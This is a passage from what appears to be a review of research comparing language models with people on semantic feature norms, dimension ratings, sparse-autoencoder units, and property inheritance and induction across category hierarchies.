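The Kelly task used very different instructions. They described a game in which a partner has to guess the word from the clues, and ruled out synonyms and "whatever comes to mind", such as "cat" for *dog*. The match with people was weak under both sets of instructions, so the wording of one prompt is unlikely to explain it. But each experiment used only one wording, so neither shows how much a better prompt might help.

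The evidence for the excess of verbal associations comes mainly from the Harpaintner task, with some support from the Slovene study. The Kelly task can't confirm it, because its coding scheme has no such type. The excess is probably larger than it appears, because the instructions for the model coder left out Harpaintner's rule that any answer that is one of the study's own nouns counts as a verbal association. The model could therefore code such an answer as an internal state.

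### Do chatbots answer like dictionaries?

Companies train chatbots to be clear and helpful, so a chatbot asked about *dignity* may list "respect" and "honour" because they would make a good definition. A person filling in a questionnaire may write about their grandmother instead. This difference could reflect the style that developers taught the models rather than the models' concepts.

The Kelly task provides some evidence against this objection. Its participants also had to define the words for somebody else, so people and models were both writing definitions meant to be useful, and the match was still weak. But people may define a word through an experience they expect their partner to share ("after you've failed" for *dejected*, an example from the instructions), while a chatbot may use more formal wording.

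A better test would use base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that turns them into chatbots. Chlapanis and colleagues tested only models with that further training. There is some reason to expect base models to give different results. Of the models compared in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the style of human writing. That result concerns style rather than property types, but it shows that a chatbot's output can poorly reflect what the model learned from text.

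Chlapanis and colleagues see the excess of verbal associations as a natural result of learning to predict words from other words, and doubt that more training on text will remove it. If so, base models should show the excess too. If base models answer more like people, the later training is the more likely cause, and developers could perhaps change that training.

### Ten runs are not ten people

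Human norms average over people with different lives. One participant may connect *freedom* with a motorbike, and another with leaving a bad marriage. Repeated runs of one model can't provide this kind of variety. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared how people and a language model interpret words like "only" and "even". The model gave the highest possible rating on every trial with "only", while people's ratings varied.

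If a model gives nearly the same four answers to a word each time, its shares for that word will be close to multiples of 0.25. Human averages take many values in between, so this alone would lower the correlation somewhat. More runs wouldn't help much. With 100 runs, the smallest Gemma model's score rose only from 0.309 to 0.322.

Researchers can make a model's answers more varied by raising its temperature, a setting that makes less probable words more likely to appear. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that temperature strongly affects how closely models' word associations resemble people's. Chlapanis and colleagues used each company's default temperature. A higher one might bring the models closer to people in which words prompt them to list feelings, but random variation is a poor substitute for different experiences and could just as easily add more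 unrelated words.

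## Do models come closer to people when the dimension is named for them?

A model listing properties of *sympathy* has to choose a few from everything it could say. If a researcher instead asks how strongly it relates *sympathy* to emotion, the topic is already chosen and the model only has to supply a number. Chlapanis and colleagues gave the same 21 models both tasks. The larger models agreed with people far better when rating words than when listing properties, though many of them did poorly at rating how strongly words relate to movement.

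### Ratings of 751 nouns

The human ratings came from a 2017 study by Joshua Troche, Sebastian Crutch and Jamie Reilly, in which about 24 people rated each noun. Of the 14 rating dimensions, five concern the senses, four concern inner states and judgements (emotion, polarity, morality and thought), three concern magnitude (space, quantity and time), one concerns social life, and one concerns self-motion.

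The table gives some of the models' correlations with people. The last column shows each model's score for listing properties of Harpaintner and colleagues' abstract words.

| Model | All 14 | Inner states | Social | Senses | Magnitude | Self-motion | Listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.787 | 0.827 | 0.839 | 0.628 | 0.583 | 0.277 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.755 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.637 | 0.393 | 0.264 |
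| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.719 | 0.753 | 0.790 | 0.883 | 0.576 | 0.119 | 0.256 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.717 | 0.733 | 0.737 | 0.846 | 0.567 | 0.432 | 0.301 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.707 | 0.754 | 0.832 | 0.729 | 0.637 | 0.495 | 0.375 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.341 | 0.736 | 0.710 | −0.161 | 0.464 | 0.528 | 0.283 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.829 | 0.704 | 0.606 | 0.614 | 0.196 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.297 | 0.588 | 0.580 | −0.086 | 0.391 | 0.491 | 0.270 |

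Size clearly helps here. In four of the five families of open models, whose sizes are public, the largest version scored well above the smallest. In the fifth, the two GPT-OSS models were almost level. Most of the improvement was in the scores for the senses. Chlapanis and colleagues describe the scores for inner states and social life as flat across sizes. That is true of Llama's scores for inner states, but Gemma's social score rose from 0.580 to 0.829.

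Larger models didn't reliably do better on self-motion, and some of the most capable models did worst on it. But self-motion is a single dimension, so the low scores could come from an unusual reading of one statement.

Chlapanis and colleagues put the human ceiling at about 0.89 in their main text and 0.78 in an appendix, where they describe the best models as essentially at the ceiling. The lower figure comes from comparing two groups of people, and chance affects both groups' averages. If a model predicted people's true average perfectly, chance would affect only the human average it was compared with, so the model could reach the square root of 0.78, or about 0.88. By this calculation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicts the published ratings about as well as a second group of people would, but it still has room to improve.

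### How different are the two tasks?

The gap between rating and listing is largest for feelings. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.779 on inner states when it rated words, but only 0.205 on internal states when it listed properties. Overall scores on the two tasks are also almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.06 across the 21 models. For example, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B have nearly identical rating scores but came first and last at listing.

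Part of the difference comes from which words were tested. The 751 nouns range from concrete to abstract, so a model could do well on the sensory dimensions just by knowing that an apple is a physical thing and justice isn't. Harpaintner's words are all abstract. If abstract words vary only half as much on a dimension as the full set does, and the model's errors stay the same size, a correlation of 0.76 on the full set would fall to about 0.50 on the abstract words.

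This matters less for emotion, because abstract words such as *grief* and *theory* vary widely in how emotional they are. Having models and people rate Harpaintner's own words would still be better.

### Senses and movement

An influential earlier study found that models rated the senses poorly. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They used two sets of human ratings:

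- The Glasgow norms supplied seven dimensions that don't refer to a particular sense or part of the body, such as valence (how good or bad something is), arousal (how exciting it is) and concreteness.
- The Lancaster norms supplied eleven that do. Six ask how much people experience a thing through a given sense, including sensations inside the body, and five ask about actions with a given part of the body, such as the foot or leg.

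For each dimension, Xu and colleagues correlated each model run with each person, and each person with other people. The table counts the cases in which the model was not significantly further from people than they were from each other.

| Dimensions | GPT-4 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

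This is a lenient test, because individual people's ratings are noisy. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.36, the average of a very large group would correlate with each person's ratings at 0.60, the square root of 0.36. A model that has learned the average view can easily agree with a person more closely than another person does, as GPT-4 did on valence. The other three models failed even this lenient test on all 33 sensory and movement comparisons, which is a serious shortfall.

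However, the study's title no longer describes the best models. In Chlapanis and colleagues' newer results, the leading models match people most closely on the senses. The finding about movement has held up better.

A low score can also reflect disagreement among people. In *Multilingual prediction of semantic norms with language models*, Peng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) collected Chinese ratings on dimensions like those of Binder and colleagues and compared them with the English ones. The two groups of raters agreed well on shape and colour (correlations above 0.75) but hardly at all on surprise. Models used to predict ratings across the two languages broadly did best on the dimensions where the two groups agreed most, and worst where they agreed least.

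### Does training on images help?

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 learned from text alone. To see whether images had helped, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly people's ratings on each dimension correlated with their ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for how easily people can imagine a thing and close to zero for taste. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the dimensions that correlated most strongly with vision. The strength of that correlation accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini's improvement on PaLM 2.

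GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its training on images, and Chlapanis and colleagues' results show that increasing a model's size can produce a similar pattern without images. Llama 3.1 learned only from text, but its score for the senses rose from −0.161 in the small version to 0.729 in the large one, while its score for inner states barely changed. Among models with eight billion parameters, the text-only Qwen3 scored 0.807 on the senses, and Qwen3-VL, which also learned from images, scored 0.300.

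A more direct test is to compare a text model with a version of it trained further on images. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four such pairs on 1,400 multiple-choice questions, such as which fruit has the roughest skin. The image-trained versions scored only 2.32 percentage points higher on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, answered 69% of the questions correctly, compared with 86% for people.

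Most models did worst on the visual questions. Many of these asked about rotated symbols or the position of an elbow, so answering them took spatial reasoning as well as knowledge of how things look. Still, the gains from image training were small, so it probably wasn't the main reason for GPT-4's improvement.

### Rating is partly a skill of its own

Naming a dimension doesn't guarantee that a model's ratings will be close to people's. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (2026), Wu, Conde and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to rate words on the eleven Lancaster dimensions. Its vision ratings correlated at −0.08 with people's, although the model can process images.

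Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, training it further on human ratings of 2,358 English words, and tested it on 1,572 others. Its correlations with human ratings now exceeded 0.8 on seven of the eleven dimensions. The model couldn't have learned from ratings of other words that people hear thunder, so it must already have had information about thunder. It probably learned mainly how to turn such information into numbers on this scale.

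Fine-tuning on Yang, Wang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions helped much less, and on five dimensions the model did no better than before. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in task. But they trained the model on about 800 questions, compared with almost 26,000 separate ratings, so the amount of training could also explain the result.

The small models in Chlapanis and colleagues' study showed more sensory knowledge when they listed properties than when they gave ratings. Gemma 3 4B's ratings for the senses had a slight negative correlation with people's. When it listed properties, it used sensorimotor ones for somewhat the same words as people did, with a correlation of 0.279. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with correlations of −0.161 for rating and 0.186 for listing.

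### Are emotion and social life weak points too?

Some newer studies find gaps in dimensions that have little to do with the senses. For *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), Hong, Shao and Feng took 766 Mandarin words from eight stories and had 20 people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate them on ten dimensions. The researchers had recorded the brain activity of one person telling the stories and of 22 people listening to the audio. They used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that active brain cells produce.

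For each dimension, Hong and colleagues estimated which part of the speaker's brain activity followed the ratings, then used that part to predict the listeners' activity. Overall, the models' ratings worked as well as people's for this prediction. But the resulting patterns differed between models and people, most strongly for animacy, emotion and socialness. The newer models' ratings agreed better with people's on every dimension except emotion and animacy.

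Emotion ratings may have had little room to improve, so a lack of improvement is not necessarily a weakness. The emotion scale ran from very negative to very positive, so it measured valence, and Xu and colleagues found that valence ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 for GPT-3.5 and 0.93 for GPT-4. The models' emotion ratings also explained some of the listeners' brain activity that the human ratings did not, so a difference from people's ratings can't be assumed to be an error. All the predictions rest on the brain activity of one speaker.

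Two other studies provide evidence of a social gap. *Probing the contents of semantic representations from text, behavior, and brain data*, by Hussain, Mata and colleagues (2024), compared static word embeddings with representations built from people's behaviour, such as their word associations. The behavioural representations held information about feelings, agency and morality that the embeddings lacked. In *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (2026), three models' ratings of animated films correlated better with people's ratings for how positive or negative a film was from moment to moment (0.434 on average) than for the characters' mental states (0.265).

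Social life was among the models' best dimensions in Chlapanis and colleagues' ratings of single words. But following what a character thinks takes more than knowing that the word *friend* is social, so the social gap may lie more in how models interpret events than in what they know about individual words.

### Finding the dimensions inside a model

Researchers can also look for these dimensions without asking the model for ratings. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used a method much like Grand and colleagues' semantic projection. They placed 360 words on 32 scales inside a model, such as one from *ugly* to *beautiful*, and the correlations between the words' positions and human ratings ranged from about 0.3 to more than 0.8. A Llama model with three billion parameters did slightly better than one with 70 billion, so small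 models can contain this information internally even if they are bad at giving ratings.

Chlapanis and colleagues used a different tool, the sparse autoencoder. Each number in a model's embedding contributes to many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the embedding as a sum of a few units from a large stock:

embedding ≈ a₁ × direction₁ + a₂ × direction₂ + …

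Each direction is a fixed list of numbers, and each *a* is how active its unit is. For example, the embedding (3, 1, 4) equals 3 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 1, 1), with every other unit at zero. During training, the autoencoder adjusts the directions so that the sum stays close to the original embedding while few units are active. Researchers hope that each unit will then stand for something a person can recognise, such as food or family. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), the units often have a recognisable meaning, but researchers still debate how well the method works.

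Chlapanis and colleagues used Google DeepMind's published sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models with four and twelve billion parameters. They searched for relevant units in two steps.

1. They chose 426 nouns that were strongly sensorimotor, emotional, social or abstract according to other human ratings. Gemini wrote ten sentences ending in each noun, such as one about friends who jump out of the dark on your birthday because they have planned a *surprise*. The researchers removed the noun and recorded which units were active just before it. A unit became a candidate if it was typically active for at least five nouns from the same group.
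2. They gave the models instructions to list properties of the 751 nouns, recorded each candidate's activity at the end of the instructions, and correlated it with people's ratings.

For most dimensions, the best unit correlated with the human ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. Units for space, quantity and time matched the ratings less well.

Picking the best of many units inflates the correlation, but not by enough to explain it. With 751 words, the best of 10,000 unrelated units would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.15. The selection matters more for Chlapanis and colleagues' observation that some units match people better than the model's own ratings do, because they chose those units for matching people, whereas the model rated the words without any such help.

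It is also unclear what the units represent. One correlated at 0.575 with the sensory ratings, but Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers used to interpret it, described it as a unit for edible food. Detecting food would be enough to track taste ratings, as with the probes for "tastes sweet". Similarly, a unit for social content seemed to concern family and kinship.

### What happens when researchers amplify a unit?

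To check that the units affect what a model writes, Chlapanis and colleagues held one unit at a time at a high level while Gemma 3 4B listed properties of Harpaintner's words. Each time, the expected type made up a larger share of the answers:

| Amplified unit | Type of property | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | sensorimotor | +5.3 |
| Self-motion | sensorimotor | +4.7 |
| Inner states | internal state and emotion | +9.4 |
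| Social | social constellation | +14.7 |
| Magnitude | verbal association | +1.7 |

The increases show that the units influence the lists, but not that the model normally uses them this way. Chlapanis and colleagues treat the experiment only as a sanity check, and say that forcing a unit to stay active doesn't close the gap with people. Adding the same number of feelings to every word's list would not change the correlation with people. To improve the correlation, the unit would have to become more active for *grief* than for *theory*.

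Amplifying one dimension can also change others. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that when they pushed a model's internal representation of a word towards *beautiful*, the model also became more likely to call it soft. These side effects tended to be larger when the two scales were closer in the model's internal space. Some of the increases in the table could therefore come from content related to a unit rather than from the dimension itself. Amplifying randomly chosen units by the same amount would show how much the lists change under any strong interference.

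### Unused information, or knowledge of how people talk?

Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have information about the senses, feelings and social life but don't use it as people do when listing properties. The autoencoder results support this, because the units were active just before the model began its list.

Ratings may test only whether a model can predict what people say about words. Xu and colleagues first asked models how much "you" experience a thing through each sense. The models answered that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience it instead. A person born blind could also answer that question about the colour of a banana. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, raise the related question of how much sensory experience language already contains. If it contains a lot, a good rating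 is weak evidence of anything beyond language. The internal units don't resolve this doubt either, because a model could form a unit for food or family from text alone.

Models may even have seen the human ratings during training, a risk for which Peng and colleagues cite work by Sean Trott. This could inflate recent models' scores on older datasets. The Lancaster norms had been public for years, but any exposure to them evidently didn't help GPT-4o mini with the vision ratings.

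The two views are compatible. Learning that people connect *grief* with sadness and tears helps a model list properties as people do, even if it learns this entirely from text. A model that produces the connection when prompted, but rarely lists feelings for the words where people do, is not using what it learned. The sceptic is right that this tells us little about whether the model's concepts are grounded in experience.

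The same comparison is missing for people. Someone may rate *trade* as quite social but then list "money", "ships" and "goods". If people's emotion ratings only weakly predict which words lead them to list feelings, a similar mismatch in models would not be surprising. Researchers could test this by collecting ratings for Harpaintner's words from both people and models. They could also ask models to list what most people would say, instead of whatever comes to mind. A much closer match to people's lists would then be good evidence that the models already had the information.

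## Do models connect properties and categories as people do?

A model could rate every word and judge every property correctly, yet know these only as separate facts. People's knowledge is more structured. They know that certain properties occur together, so someone who hears that an unfamiliar animal has feathers will also expect it to have wings and lay eggs. They also apply a category's properties to its members, so if Luna is a cat, she can presumably meow, even if nobody has said so. Finally, people extend new facts to similar cases. If they are told that robins have sesamoid bones, they expect sparrows to have them too, but are much less sure about whales.

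Psychologists use the term "property inheritance" for inferring that a member of a category has the category's properties, and "property induction" for inferring that sparrows have a property because robins do. Researchers have tested language models on both, and have also tested whether a model treats the same concepts as similar from one task to the next.

### Three tasks, one structure?

If someone's knowledge of tools and reptiles has a single underlying structure, different tasks should reveal it. Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. Belgian students had already listed properties for these concepts in Dutch. Eighteen American online workers then chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and ten rated every pair for similarity from 1 to 7.

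From each task, the researchers made a map with similar concepts close together. They rotated and rescaled one map to fit another, then calculated how much of the variation in distances the two shared. A score of 1 means the maps have the same shape. GPT-3 also did all three tasks.

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Property lists and choices | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Property lists and ratings | 0.84 | below 0.50 |
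| Choices and ratings | 0.72 | below 0.50 |

Suresh and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 may have no stable conceptual core. They argued that because a word's embedding depends on its context, it's unclear whether the word by itself has any meaning in the model.

These numbers are limited evidence for that conclusion. Most of the inconsistency comes from the rating task, and a model that uses a seven-point scale poorly will produce a poor map even if it has the relevant information. GPT-3's other two maps agreed with each other as well as people's choices and ratings did. The concepts also fell into two easily separated groups, tools and reptiles, and this division made up most of the structure in the human maps. Two maps could therefore agree fairly well without agreeing about which reptiles are alike.

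Later work has tested many more models, but mostly on one task. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave the choice task to 77 open models with up to 42 billion parameters. Each model made 35,000 choices among 128 everyday objects. The researchers compared the resulting maps with one built from the judgements of 12,340 people.

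Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, predicted a human-like map better than any other factor. Larger models matched people better on average, with a correlation of 0.45, but size made no significant difference after controlling for the other factors. Training on images did not help either. The main results were similar for 213 emotion words.

Instruction tuning may not have changed the models' concepts, though. A base model could represent a lion as closer to a tiger than to a banjo and still reply with something irrelevant, which would distort its map. Human-like similarities between objects seem fairly easy to learn from text, since Studdiford and colleagues found that FastText's static word embeddings, which don't follow instructions, matched people notably well. Greater capability doesn't guarantee a closer match, as the far more capable GPT-5.4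 matched people less well than some of the open models did.

Some of the remaining mismatch may come from what people count as similar. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives examples in which people matched "cat" with "meow" and "dryer" with "lint", while models chose "rat" and "dishwasher". The examples are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they run opposite to the listing results for abstract words, where models relied on verbal associations more than people did.

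It is still unclear whether newer models keep the same structure across tasks. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, examined how 23 base models embed words in different prompts, such as one that directed attention to a word's category and another to the feelings it evokes. Each prompt moved different words in different directions, and abstract words moved less predictably than concrete ones. But the relations among the words were similar from model to model.

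Hu and colleagues suggest that concepts can therefore be flexible and stable at once. However, Suresh and colleagues were looking for stability across prompts rather than agreement between models. Two models could agree under every prompt and still both rearrange their concepts whenever the prompt changes. Repeating the original three tasks with current models, and with more than tools and reptiles, would test stability across prompts more directly.

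### A wug is a robin

*COMPS* also tests inheritance. Using the 152 animals in the set, Misra and colleagues introduced an invented word as a kind of known animal: "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." As in the plain pairs, a model should give "can fly" a higher probability here than in the wrong version, where the wug is a penguin.

The 22 models did slightly better on these sentences than on plain ones such as "A robin can fly". But a model could still succeed by word association alone, so the harder version adds a distractor: "A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin." The model has to give "can fly" a higher probability after "a wug" than after "a dax". Both the robin and the penguin are mentioned in either case, so the model can only answer correctly by using the link between "wug" and "robin".

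| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Known animals only | 67.1% |
| Invented word, no distractor | 68.9% |
| Distractor before the relevant sentence | 59.2% |
| Distractor between the relevant sentence and the conclusion | 47.2% |

An intervening distractor reduced the models to about chance, which is 50% in every row. Among models that process text from left to right, the larger ones did worse. GPT-J, the largest of them, fell to 26 points below chance, even though this analysis included only pairs it had got right in the plain version. This means GPT-J usually assigned the property to the invented word that came last.

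The drop shows that much of the models' success without a distractor came from associations between words. It doesn't show that the models differ from people, because Misra and colleagues didn't test people. Some participants would probably also lose track after reading a few hundred sentences with invented nouns such as "wug" and "dax".

Newer models do better when the prompt includes worked examples. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald, 2024) tested 12 models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on the distractor sentences. Without examples, the eight base models were still at chance. With up to six examples, many rose to about the level they reached on the plain properties.

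If the first invented word is the right answer in every example, a model can also learn a shortcut, which is to favour the first word and ignore the animals. The researchers tested each model on some items where this shortcut worked and others where it failed. Most models handled both kinds of item when they had to complete a sentence. When the prompt instead asked which of the two had a flat tail, several older models followed the shortcut, but Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and the four instruction-tuned models stayed well above chance. One of the instruction-tuned models, OLMo, still favoured the first word even when the second was correct in every example.

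*COMPS* is now part of the official evaluation for the BabyLM Challenge, in which entrants train small models on limited amounts of text (*Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, 2026). *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) gave such models information from image models at the start of training. Accuracy rose by 1.37 percentage points on the plain properties and by 3.65 points with an invented word, but hardly changed with a distractor. The added information therefore helped only on tests where word association could be enough.

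A test of three short sentences would probably be easy for the leading models of 2026, so a harder test is more useful. *DERELAB* (2026) describes one that uses invented words and allows exceptions. In this test, a property passes down a category hierarchy until a statement blocks it, and a more specific statement can restore it lower down. Real categories also work this way. For example, birds fly and penguins don't, but a penguin in an aeroplane does.

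### Robins inherit more than penguins

Strict inheritance may be the wrong standard for judging whether a model resembles people. In 1998, the psychologist Steven Sloman found that people who learn a new fact about birds are more willing to apply it to robins than to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds. Sloman suggested that people may judge how similar the two categories are rather than consult a stored category hierarchy.

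Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, looked for the same tendency in four instruction-tuned models with two to nine billion parameters. They asked the models questions such as whether corgis are "daxable", given that dogs are. Half of the pairs were a category and one of its members, and the rest were a category and something outside it, either similar (bird and bee) or dissimilar (bird and cabinet).

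The models gave the right answer for 79% to 90% of the pairs. They were also more inclined to answer yes when the two things in a pair were more alike, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 for a similarity measure based on people's judgements. Those correlations partly reflect category membership, because the researchers represented each category as the average of its members, which automatically makes the members similar to it. But similarity still mattered when they analysed members and non-members separately. Hesitating over an unusual member of a category, such as a penguin among birds, is a mistake by the strict standard, but people hesitate over it too.

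### From robins to sparrows

Research on property induction uses "blank" properties, such as having sesamoid bones, that participants know nothing about, so that their answers depend only on how they relate the animals. In 1990, Daniel Osherson and colleagues catalogued the patterns in people's answers. In *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023), Han, Ransom and colleagues tested eleven of these patterns by asking 110 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which of two arguments was stronger. The table shows four of the patterns.

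| Stronger argument, according to Osherson | Weaker argument | People in 2023 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| robins and blue jays, so sparrows | robins and blue jays, so geese | agreed | agreed |
| robins, so all birds | penguins, so all birds | agreed | agreed |
| hippos and hamsters, so all mammals | hippos and rhinos, so all mammals | no clear preference | agreed |
| flies, so bees | flies and orangutans, so bees | mostly agreed | chose the opposite |

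Osherson and colleagues explained these patterns with a model based on similarity and coverage. Coverage measures how well the known cases represent a whole category. For each member of the category, one takes its similarity to the closest known case, and then averages over the members:

strength of "all mammals" = average, over mammals, of the similarity to the closest known case

Suppose that the only mammals are cats, lions, giraffes and cows, with these invented similarities:

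| | cat | lion | giraffe | cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| lion | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| giraffe | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |

If cats and lions have the property, the four values are 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.4, so the coverage is 0.70. If cats and giraffes have it, the values are 1, 0.8, 1 and 0.6, and the coverage rises to 0.85. Varied evidence therefore gives a general conclusion stronger support. For a conclusion about one kind of animal, the model combines coverage with that animal's similarity to the most similar animal known to have the property.

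GPT-3.5 matched few of the patterns that people showed and often seemed to respond to the order of the arguments. GPT-4 matched most of them, though Han and colleagues reported its results with the best of four prompts. It failed most clearly on the argument about bees, which people find weaker when orangutans are added to the evidence. People probably assume that somebody chose the facts to be helpful, and a helpful speaker with a fact about insects would have no reason to mention an ape. GPT-4 tended to treat the orangutan as further supporting evidence.

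None of this shows where a model's inductions come from. GPT-4's training data included an unknown amount of text about robins and sparrows, and quite possibly about Osherson's experiments.

### Eight invented entities

In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing both the entities and their properties. They arranged eight entities, with names like "bisder" and "ruper", in a category hierarchy with three levels. The top category contains all eight, which are divided into two groups of four, and each group is divided into two pairs. Each category has two properties of its own, which all its members share. Entities in the same pair therefore have six properties in common, those in the same group but different pairs have four, and those in different groups have two.

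The researchers used 30 templates to write these facts as sentences such as "bisder gruffles deakly". No sentence names a category or says that two entities belong together, so a model can discover the hierarchy only from which entities share which properties.

They then mixed the sentences into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models whose developers publish saved copies from many stages of training. The models had between 70 million and seven billion parameters and were still trained to predict the next word. Over 5,000 training steps, the invented facts made up about 2% to 4% of the text.

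To measure induction, the researchers gave one entity an extra property and never mentioned it for the other member of its pair, which they called the target. Each of the six entities outside the pair got an extra property too. If a model has learned the hierarchy, it should expect the target to share its partner's extra property more than anybody else's:

induction advantage = log p(partner's property | target) − average log p(outsider's property | target)

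The researchers averaged this advantage over 12 sentence templates, ten of which the models hadn't seen in training. Suppose a model gives the partner's property a probability of 0.08 and each outsider's property 0.02. The advantage is then the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. An advantage of zero would mean the pair makes no difference. In the test, the prompt already contained the verb, and the competing adverbs had the same number of tokens, so no property could score higher just because it was shorter.

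The models learned induction from next-word prediction alone. They gave the highest probability to facts in the training text, a lower probability to the target having the partner's property, and the lowest to the target having the outsiders' properties. The difference between partner and outsiders disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training text, so it came from those properties rather than from the names or the templates.

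The hierarchy also appeared in the models' embeddings. Entities that shared more categories had more similar embeddings, and a clustering method rebuilt the whole hierarchy from the embeddings of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The method always produces a balanced tree, so it could recover only how the entities were grouped, not the tree's shape. Eight entities can be arranged in such a tree in 315 ways, so a perfect result is still very unlikely by chance. The same method failed on the model's embeddings from before it was given the invented facts.

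In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) found similar traces of real hierarchies. They trained linear maps that connect the embedding of a thing with that of its category. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps identified the right category for 72% of organisms. By editing the embeddings, the researchers could also change the model's predictions, for example making it place the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan.

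### Earlier training helped and size hurt

Sobotka and colleagues also started from models at different stages of training. With a few exceptions, models already trained on more ordinary text showed stronger induction, though that text did not mention the invented entities.

Model size had the opposite effect. With the amount of data fixed, the advantage shrank as models grew and was largest in the smallest model of each family. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize the facts so quickly that they gain little from grouping the entities. The larger Pythia models did memorize faster and showed less induction in the first 1,000 steps. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't vary the amount of data together with model size.

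Weaker induction may be reasonable here, because the training text repeats the target's six shared properties thousands of times and never mentions the seventh. A model that fits this text more closely could reasonably treat the omission as evidence that the target lacks the seventh property. A person who hears a single fact about robins has no such evidence about sparrows. Researchers could test whether larger models really generalize less by mentioning the target only a few times in the training text.

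The models' learning was also easy to disrupt. Both the facts and the induction faded within a few hundred steps after the invented sentences stopped. When the researchers regrouped the same entities into new categories, models lost the old grouping and learned the new one less well than models that had never seen the old one. Given enough examples of a different grouping in the prompt, two models with about a billion parameters followed that grouping instead of the one they had learned in training.

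### How human is this?

Like people, the models extend a property further within a category than across categories. The effect of earlier training loosely resembles child development, in which children generalize more systematically as they learn more about categories. But the children had been learning about the categories in question, while the models had only become better at English.

Fast forgetting looks less human, but the time scales are hard to compare. In 300 training steps, a Pythia model processes about 20 million tokens, the equivalent of more than a hundred novels. Many people would also forget eight meaningless names after reading that much. The effect of size has no obvious human counterpart.

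The tidy hierarchy makes it possible to separate induction from recall, and it shows that shared properties in text are enough to produce category-based induction. But it can't show whether a model uses categories or just similarity, the question Sloman raised about people. The members of a pair belong to the same category and also share the most properties, so both explanations predict the same result. Distinguishing them would require an entity that shares most of its properties with one category but belongs to another, such as a bat, which resembles birds but is a mammal.

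The hierarchy leaves out other things that affect human induction. All its members are equally typical, whereas a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. It has no exceptions, and no entity belongs to two overlapping categories, the way a parrot is both a bird and a pet. Sobotka and colleagues expect a larger or messier hierarchy to weaken the effect rather than reverse it, but they haven't tested one. They also didn't test whether the models respond to varied evidence, or to an out-of-place fact like the one about orangutans.

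The invented properties don't belong to any type, because "gruffles deakly" could describe an animal's anatomy, its habits or its surroundings. People use a property's type to judge which other animals are likely to share it. If robins have an unusual bone, people would naturally guess that sparrows have it too. But if robins in one garden have caught a parasite from the pond, the frogs there are a better guess than sparrows elsewhere. An experiment could use two kinds of invented property, one that follows the category hierarchy and one that follows where the entities live. It would show whether a model learns to extend the first kind to entities in related categories and the second to entities that live in the same place.

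## What can a match or mismatch between models and people show?

Even if a model listed exactly the properties in the norms, in the right proportions, for every word, that wouldn't show that it has the concepts people have. Norms are averages, and an average may not describe any one person. The model may also have been trained on the norms, or may produce the same answers in a different way than people do. A poor match is no easier to interpret, because people also sometimes give the kinds of answer that make a model seem to lack a concept.

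### Which people?

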